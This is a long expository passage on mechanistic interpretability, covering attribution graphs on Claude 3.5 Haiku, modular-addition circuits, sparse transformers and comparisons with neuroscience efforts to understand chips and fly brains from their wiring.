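JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder learns the weights W and V. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

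They could then replace all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude the easiest cases, they used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement partially reconstructs the model, but it is wrong too often to be treated as the model itself.

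### Attribution graphs

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time. They make an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers and add "error nodes" that make up the difference between its predictions and the real outputs. The substitute now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
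3. They calculate the influence of each feature on each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a constant. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least for the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
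5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match doesn't show that the original model uses the same mechanism. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The second went directly from Dallas to Austin.

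When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This feature-patching experiment is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement between such experiments and the graph is automatic, because of how they hold earlier layers fixed. They rely most on changes in the model's final output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

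*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses a medical case from the same research to show why the connections matter as well as the features. The prompt described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. It could have made this suggestion through a superficial association between symptoms, or by first considering pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. The graph showed that it had considered pre-eclampsia first. After the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of its second-choice diagnosis.

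Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One computes the final digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the same final digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

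These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

After Anthropic released the software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, reproduced many of the findings on smaller models. In their joint account, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They also report that transcoders can break up geometric structure. For example, other researchers had found evidence that language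 models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas the graphs for addition show what look like entries in a lookup table.

### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

To build an attribution graph, a researcher uses a method that picks out the important parts of the network, called the circuit, and then tries to understand what they do together. A researcher can instead propose an algorithm first, work out which intermediate values it would need, and look for these inside the network. Activation patching suits this second approach because the researcher can use the proposed algorithm to predict which activation replacements should change the output and how.

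Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, with researchers forming hypotheses by reading the structure and testing them by reconstructing the behaviour. They argue that mechanisms inside models are often too surprising to guess in advance. Both approaches can fail. A researcher who starts from the circuit may end up with hundreds of nodes and no idea what they compute. One who starts from an algorithm may find something in the model that fits it and stop looking, even though another algorithm would fit equally well.

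Yona's reverse engineers mostly begin with a guess. In the best-known success in interpretability, researchers combined the two approaches. They first noticed a regular pattern in the weights and then tested a complete algorithm that would account for it.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered these correctly but failed on the others, apparently because it had memorised the answers. It began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking".

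Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock, adding three hours means turning the hand by 90 degrees, and going past 12 takes care of itself. The network does something similar on several circles at once:

1. It represents each input number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting up by 113 always leads back to the starting point.
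2. It combines the two inputs a and b to get the coordinates of their sum:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the results from all the circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

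The main network in the study used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One circle would be enough in theory, but the best wrong answer would then score about 0.998 against 1 for the right one, which leaves little margin. With five equally weighted circles, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one is not close to the right answer on any circle, and it scores about −2.

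Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The weights that turn the MLP layer's activations into scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. For 433 of the 512 units in that layer, a simple formula with a single value of k accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. When the researchers replaced each of these units with its formula, accuracy didn't change, and the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose by only 3%.

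They also removed parts of the computation. Keeping only the five frequencies in the network's scores reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

This account goes well beyond what Jonas and Kording learned about their chip. It covers every step from input to output, applies to all 12,769 pairs, and can replace much of the network without harming its performance. Nanda and colleagues also checked how much the network relied on the five frequencies at different points in training. They found that the algorithm had been forming gradually, undetected by tests of behaviour, for thousands of passes before performance on new pairs improved.

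The task was very well suited to this kind of analysis, though. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025), which finds a similar algorithm in another type of network, explains that researchers choose such tasks because they already know what a good solution should look like. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks.

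### The Clock and the Pizza

Later work showed that knowing a network's task and rough design isn't enough to predict its algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with normal attention used the rotation method, which the researchers named the Clock. Others had a fixed attention pattern that gave every token equal weight. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and answered every pair correctly, but used a different method, the Pizza.

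A Pizza network takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. For inputs a and b, this midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. MLP units compute absolute values easily. The Clock instead has to multiply its inputs together, which normal attention makes possible.

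The two methods give different scores to the correct answer. A Clock network's score for an answer c on one circle is cos(w(a + b − c)). A Pizza network's score is this value multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it also depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The two pairs have different sums, but a Pizza network can't distinguish them using that circle alone. The networks compensated by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and with three circles it was 91%.

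Zhong and colleagues used this difference to check which method a network had learned. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores on each main circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained many networks with varying amounts of normal attention. The learned method switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and the switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third placed the numbers on circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, most of which they left unexplained.

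Some researchers now doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared whole groups of units across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs use equivalent representations and the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also finds a shared method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. But nobody disputes that the networks' internal calculations differ in detail, or that researchers had to analyse more than the networks' answers to find those differences.

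### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each unit had few connections to trace.

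They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar overall performance.

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, which are enough on their own to perform the task almost perfectly. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

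Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would cause mistakes by diluting the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause them by raising it. The full model failed in both cases as expected. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

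This result meets the prediction standard of understanding, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict errors on new kinds of input. However, Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work to interpret. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the approach to produce a competitive frontier model.

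They therefore also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary and accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Success with a network trained to be readable is only indirect evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

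### Using language models as interpreters

Even a sparse model has tens of thousands of weights, so researchers have begun to use language models to interpret them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and record where in a body of text this most changes the model's predictions. A language model then writes short programs to describe those places, such as "the token is a number in the 200s". To test a description, the researchers restore the weight only in the places that fit it. If the description is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

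A weight counted as interpretable only if its description kept working on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. This supports the claim that sparse training makes networks easier to read. But the other 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model, one of the most readable language models available, still have no reliable short description. The descriptions that passed specify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

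Others have automated the interpretation of attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that traces a graph, groups its features and describes each group. The paper applies the system to questions about state capitals like the Dallas one. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five variations on it to help show what each feature responds to. In all of these systems, people designed the procedure and the AI carries out particular steps. The systems save a lot of work, but they depend on the features or weights being suitable units.

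### A failure on GPT-2 small

The interpretability researcher David Udell and his team tested whether sparse autoencoders could fully explain any ordinary prediction by GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Udell reports that the autoencoders' features didn't provide an explanation. The team reimplemented a published method for finding circuits without a hypothesis in advance. The method uses derivatives to estimate how much each feature affects the model's error and later features, then keeps the largest effects.

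They tried five prompts and looked first at the feature with the most influence on the next token. That feature matched the model's top prediction in only two cases, the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" in Hamlet's line. It favoured capitalised transition words for "Make America Great" and computer code for a line from the song "Good Morning Starshine".

The team traced the three strongest influences on the features in the two successful cases. In both cases, two of the three had no clear meaning and the third seemed to represent casual exclamations. Udell argues that if the last step before the output makes no sense, the earlier steps can't explain the output either. Removing some individual features had sensible effects, but this didn't show why the model had made its prediction.

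Five prompts on one small model are too few to show that reading an algorithm from structure fails in general, and Udell doesn't claim that it does. Udell blames the use of separate autoencoders at each point in the network and thinks cross-layer transcoders solve the problem, citing Anthropic's account of two-digit addition as a full algorithm. That seems too generous, because the researchers who make graphs with these transcoders describe them as traces of single calculations.

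Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a test of cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, in which the AI company Goodfire studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire found interpretable features that help with the task. Some favoured larger numbers only when the starting year ended in a number near 11, and others favoured larger numbers whatever the year was. But another feature favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task, and the overall picture differed from the circuit earlier researchers had found in the same model.

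## The view that understanding means rebuilding the behaviour

Some scientists think people understand a system only once they can build something that does what it does, so research of this kind should produce a working replacement. Goodfire's list of features doesn't meet that standard, because nobody could run it in place of GPT-2. Biologists and neuroscientists developed this view long before large language models existed, and often argued for it with stories about researchers who study a machine without an engineer's knowledge.

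### The radio

The best known of these stories comes from Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet they seemed to understand it less as the facts piled up. To find out whether biologists' methods were to blame, Lazebnik imagined them trying to fix a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts, a problem with a known solution.

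The biologists in the story buy a large supply of identical working radios. They sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time. Someone finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long, extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that some radios don't need this object and need a graphite one instead. The two laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs. An engineer would probably guess at once that the two objects are aerials for different wavebands.

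Eventually, the biologists catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. If a part has burned out, they can see that it is blackened and replace it. But the radio also has adjustable parts, and if several of these are out of tune, their appearance and connections don't show it. Lazebnik compares the biologists' chance of fixing such a fault to a monkey's chance of typing a Burns poem.

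An engineer could almost certainly fix the radio, and Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers and biologists use different languages. Biologists draw the protein they study in the middle of a page, with arrows to everything else. Engineers draw circuit diagrams, which follow fixed rules and include quantities such as the capacitance of each capacitor. Engineers can therefore recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen, and calculate what the device will do.

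### The computer

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, replaces the radio with a computer and has each school of neuroscience study it. One researcher tapes electrodes to the motherboard and finds bursts of high-frequency activity near the disk controller whenever the computer reads its disk. Others build a camera that records the heat from each part. They find that the processor's activity rises and falls with that of many other parts, so they call the processor a hub. They also learn to diagnose a broken disk controller by comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 faulty ones.

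A neurophysiologist then lowers an electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds weakly to certain numbers. Nearby spots do the same, so the neurophysiologist calls the region a number representation area. It is actually the part of the chip that does arithmetic on fractions, and each spot carries one bit of a number. Finally, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that people have hit with hammers and concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video.

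None of these findings would help anyone build a computer, though most are true and the diagnostic test would be useful. Brown borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that people who can't recreate something may not have understood it. Brown wants neuroscientists to share a framework of mechanistic models, as electrical engineers share circuit theory, and to design experiments that could prove particular models wrong.

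Similar arguments had been around for decades. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell criticised psychologists for testing one hypothesis about the mind at a time and called for models that could perform whole tasks. Jonas and Kording list several earlier versions of the thought experiment they turned into a real experiment, including Brown's tale and Bartlett Mel's 2000 article *In the brain, the model is the goal*, whose title sums up this view.

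They also list a paper that poses more of a problem for inferring how a system works from what it does. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) applied reverse engineering to a neural system whose mechanism they already knew. They showed that the method can lead to a "perfectly valid but wrong" principle of design, even with a primitive task, an unchanging environment and practically unlimited access to the system.

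### The argument and the chip

The reasoning behind these stories has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Catalogues of parts, correlations between them, and records of what each removal breaks do not enable anyone to reproduce a system.
2. A person understands how a system works only if they could reproduce what it does.
3. Understanding a system therefore requires a model that runs.

Psychology provides plenty of support for the claim about catalogues. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, complains that most explanations in these fields only put a phenomenon into a category or name a brain area active at the time. Psychologists say that some objects attract attention because they are salient, which means they tend to attract attention. Others explain how people imagine what someone else is thinking by pointing to a region that, in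 Hommel's words, "somehow does it". Hommel contrasts this with explaining why a car moves, which requires describing the engine, transmission and wheels and how they act on one another.

However, a good enough catalogue makes reproduction possible. The 6502's netlist is a list of parts and connections, and James and colleagues got a working chip from it because they knew what a transistor does. Lazebnik's biologists also have a list of connections, but they don't know what a capacitor is or how the adjustable parts are set. The engineer in the same story succeeds by reading a circuit diagram. Brown writes that an engineer who has traced the components and drawn the diagram already understands the radio.

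Lazebnik's radio analogy supports reading structure as much as rebuilding behaviour. It is a good argument against removing parts at random and against diagrams without quantities. But someone who expects to read a neural network's algorithm from its weights could accept both points, and add that the weights are the kind of quantitative diagram Lazebnik wanted.

The other premise is that understanding a system requires being able to reproduce it. Some neuroengineers are trying to meet a demanding version of this standard by building artificial parts to take over from sensory or memory circuits in the brain. The premise does not imply that anyone who can reproduce a system understands it, though it is easily confused with that much stronger claim. The 6502 is a clear counterexample to the stronger claim. The simulation ran the games, but neither running it nor analysing it with neuroscientists'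 methods explained how the chip works. Jonas and Kording already knew this from computer engineering.

Neuroscientists who simulate brains describe the same problem. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) write that simulations alone often don't reveal the mechanisms behind realistic activity. They therefore used a mean-field reduction, a simplified theory that replaces individual neurons with population averages. The commentary *Memory, modelling and Marr* (2015) raises a related concern about projects such as the Human Brain Project, which tried to build enormous simulations without a particular computation in mind.

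*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds to Jonas and Kording. It argues that simulating a complete circuit can show what the circuit computes, but not necessarily how its components interact. Its example is the circuit that keeps track of which way a fruit fly is facing. The paper works out the circuit's effective layout, then searches for connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, in which a patch of activity moves round a ring of neurons as the fly turns. This is rather limited evidence that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, because the circuit has fewer than a hundred neurons and the author already had the idea of a ring attractor to test.

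### Two ways to copy a 6502

Defenders of rebuilding can reply that Jonas and Kording had an emulation of the 6502 chip, but understanding requires a reconstruction. The chip illustrates the difference well because programmers have copied it in both ways.

The transistor-level simulator copies the chip itself. To add two numbers, it updates the wires again and again until they settle, and no line of its code mentions addition. An instruction-level emulator, the kind that gamers use, has no wires. It stores the contents of the registers as ordinary numbers and repeats a short loop, in which it reads the next instruction from memory, looks up the rule for that instruction and applies it. The main part of the rule for adding looks like this, where A is the accumulator, M is the number to add and C is the carry:

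- total = A + M + C
- new A = the remainder after dividing total by 256
- new C = 1 if total is more than 255, and 0 otherwise

The 6502's add instruction sums the accumulator (A), a byte from memory (M) and the carry flag (C). If A is 200, M is 100 and C is 0, the total is 300, so A becomes 44 and C becomes 1. The 6502 has only 56 documented instructions, and a programmer can write rules for them from the manual without seeing a netlist. Someone who reads the resulting emulator learns what the chip does with each instruction, which they would not learn from watching voltages change.

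They learn nothing about its transistors, though. The emulator has none to break, so it can't show which ones Donkey Kong needs. The emulator may also be wrong wherever the manual is incomplete. An instruction code is one byte, so there are 256 possible codes, but the manual defines only 151. The chip doesn't reject the rest. For example, code A5 (in base 16) loads a number into the accumulator, and A6 loads one into register X. A7, which isn't in the manual, loads the same number into both.

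The transistor-level simulator gets A7 right automatically, while an instruction-level emulator does so only if its programmer knew about A7 and added a rule for it. Neither program contains the reason for A7's behaviour, which somebody has to work out from the decoder's wiring. In binary, A5 ends in 01 and A6 in 10. These endings switch on different parts of the decoder, and A7, which ends in 11, switches on both.

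Jonas and Kording hoped their analyses would lead towards an account with several levels, from the instruction cycle down to single transistors. The instruction-level emulator provides only the top level. It includes the registers and the cycle of reading and carrying out instructions, but it adds using the built-in addition of the computer it runs on, so it doesn't show how the 6502 adds.

The emulator also doesn't explain the games, because it reconstructs the chip and not the programs that run on it. It carries out Donkey Kong's bytes one after another, just as the transistor-level simulator does. Someone who wanted to know how the game determines where a barrel rolls would have to reconstruct the game's program as well.

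For a neural network, running the weights is like running the netlist. A reconstruction would be something like the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found for addition modulo 113, which takes a few lines of trigonometry and could replace most of the network. Nobody has anything comparable for a whole language model.

### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

A reconstruction can reproduce a system's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the system works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine built to pass as human in a typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. The machine could converse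 as well as its programmers, but it only looks up replies, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own.

Nobody could build this machine. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of only 1,000 characters, and the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block only needed the machine to be conceivable, because the argument was about what intelligence is.

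Requiring a reconstruction to be simpler than the original rules out Block's machine but not every wrong mechanism, as the two-unit adder showed. For example, *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) examined 47 simulated networks of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar experiences apart. All 47 did this acceptably, but their connection strengths varied enormously. In one network, a whole class of neurons never fired, yet it performed about as well as networks in which they did.

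The choice of behaviour to match also matters. The 6502 has rhythms that look rather like a brain's, and someone could probably reproduce them with coupled oscillators, which neuroscientists often use to model brain activity. Jonas and Kording say such a model would make little sense for a processor. It would run and might match the recordings, but it wouldn't compute anything.

Many philosophers of science therefore deny that a simulation explains a system just because it predicts the system well. David Kaplan and Carl Craver say in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) that a model explains only as far as its variables, and the relationships between them, correspond to the real components or activities of the mechanism and the causal relationships between those. Block's table fails this test completely if the system it imitates is a person.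 Hommel relies on a similar account by the philosopher William Bechtel, who defines a mechanism as something that performs its function because of its parts, their operations and how they are organised.

A model can meet this standard without including every physical detail. Hommel points out that an account of engines, transmissions and wheels applies to both petrol and electric cars, and argues that a theory of mental processes can be fully mechanistic without mentioning neurons. By the same reasoning, the instruction-level emulator explains part of how a 6502 works. The chip has an accumulator, and after each documented instruction it holds the same number as the emulator's. If someone changed that number in both, the chip and the emulator would continue to match.

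Making matching changes inside the model and the real system is therefore a much better test than comparing their outputs. It also brings the two views closer, because a researcher must know which part of the system corresponds to which part of the model. Scientists who build simulations from brain wiring know this from the start.

### The worm's missing settings

Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. Researchers spent about a decade tracing its neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). If wiring were all that mattered, the worm should have been the first animal whose nervous system anyone could reproduce and explain.

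*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) mentions a mathematical analysis of the wiring that rediscovered several circuits biologists already knew. But when researchers measured how activity spreads through the worm's neurons, the anatomical connections alone didn't predict it well. Some signals travel outside the synapses (the junctions between neurons), so they don't appear in the wiring diagram. The 2024 paper also mentions models of the worm's whole brain, whose builders used the anatomy as a constraint but had to fit the models to recordings of neural activity.

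Someone with only the wiring diagram is in much the same position as Lazebnik's biologists with their untuned radio. Kyllmann and Keesey explain that the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't translate directly into the strength of the connection. The diagram also doesn't show how excitable each neuron is, which chemicals are currently changing its behaviour, or how its connections change with experience. They conclude that connectomes are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. James and colleagues could run the 6502 from its netlist because they knew how its transistors work, and all of them work in the same simple way.

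### A fly brain with one free parameter

The fruit fly has a much larger nervous system than the worm, and the map of its central brain includes more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simulation. They gave every neuron a voltage v and an input g, which change over time according to the same two equations:

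- dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T
- dg/dt = −g / τ

V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and the constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. With no input, v drifts back to V. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a short delay, this changes g in each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts.

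A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses per second, the neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the model's success depended on the real wiring.

They then stimulated 106 types of neuron one at a time, first in the model and then in living flies, using light. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without these 106, the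 figure is 84%.

The most impressive predictions were about things nobody knew. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, helps to attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, wouldn't stop it from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

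Explaining a prediction can take much further work, as one about grooming shows. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model correctly predicted that the first group would strongly activate this neuron and the second wouldn't. To find out why, Shiu and colleagues had to look inside the model, where they found three apparently inhibitory neurons that receive signals from the second group and connect to the grooming neuron. When they silenced these three in the model, the second group could activate the grooming neuron too. They have not yet tried this in a fly.

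Some of the model's failures were also informative. It wrongly predicted that Phantom neurons would have no effect on feeding. Phantom seems to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would free the neurons that the other one normally suppresses. In the model, neurons fire only when stimulated, so Phantom has no activity to inhibit. The model was also wrong about another type, Usnea, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea depends on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out.

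This is an emulation, although a very simplified one, because it copies the brain neuron by neuron. It is mainly useful for experiments, because researchers can easily silence hundreds of its neurons and decide which few to test in real flies. Lesions were much more informative here than on the 6502, probably in part because Shiu and colleagues chose a single behaviour with a known input and output. Jonas and Kording had suggested much the same approach to improve their own lesion experiments.

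### Fifty models of fly vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting visual system to build a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left 734 unknown values. They set these values by training the model to detect motion in video clips, using the usual methods for artificial neural networks. They didn't use any recordings from real neurons.

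They trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task and compared the predictions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types where biologists had established the answer. They also correctly identified two families of neurons, T4 and T5, as sensitive to the direction of motion. Identifying this sensitivity required the training, since models with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns predicted responses to light and dark well but responses to direction poorly.

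But the 50 models didn't all work the same way. In a real fly, T4c neurons respond to bright edges that move upwards. Lappalainen and colleagues found one group of models in which T4c neurons did this, another in which they preferred downward motion, and a third in which they had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group did best, but the differences are so small that performance alone would be a weak reason for choosing it.

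The researchers traced the disagreement to two types of neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4 neurons from either side. One normally responds to light and the other to dark, but these responses were swapped in the models that preferred downward motion. Measuring the preferred direction of T4c neurons in a real fly therefore rules out the wrong models, and the remaining ones will also be right about Mi4 and Mi9.

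Lappalainen and colleagues did get an explanation from the correct group. A T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from points to the side. The timing of the inhibition depends on which way an edge is moving, so the neuron responds more strongly to one direction than the other. This agrees with recordings from flies. As with grooming, the explanation came from studying the parts of a working model after the researchers had built it.

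Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained artificial "student" networks that had the same wiring as a "teacher" network but different initial neuron properties. Students often learned the teacher's task with different internal activity. When the students also had to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, these differences could disappear. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a fixed wiring diagram allows many kinds of activity, but that a few recordings can settle which kind is right.

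How much the wiring reveals also depends on how dense it is. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated one network as the real system and trained another with the same connections but unknown strengths. The typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. Supplying rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. People who study trained neural networks already know every strength exactly, so they don't have this problem.

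Fly research also includes a case where reading the wiring diagram worked. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) analysed the connections of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system and predicted that they detect the orientation of lines and edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for one family, the Dm3 neurons. Vision scientists had studied orientation detectors in mammals for decades, so Seung knew what sort of circuit to look for, an advantage that Jonas and Kording said they lacked with their chip.

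### Rebuilding video games

Hobbyists who recover the source code of old video games read the original program and rebuild it at the same time. They can already play a game on an emulator, but the game's program is still a long string of machine instructions. They aim to write source code that does the same thing and that a person can read and change.

In the strictest projects, a hobbyist studies a stretch of machine instructions and writes a function that could have produced them. They compile it with the compiler the game's developers used, compare the result with the original byte by byte, and revise the function until the two match. A lookup table of the game's behaviour could never pass this test. Once every byte matches, the new source code compiles to the original program, so it behaves identically whatever the player does.

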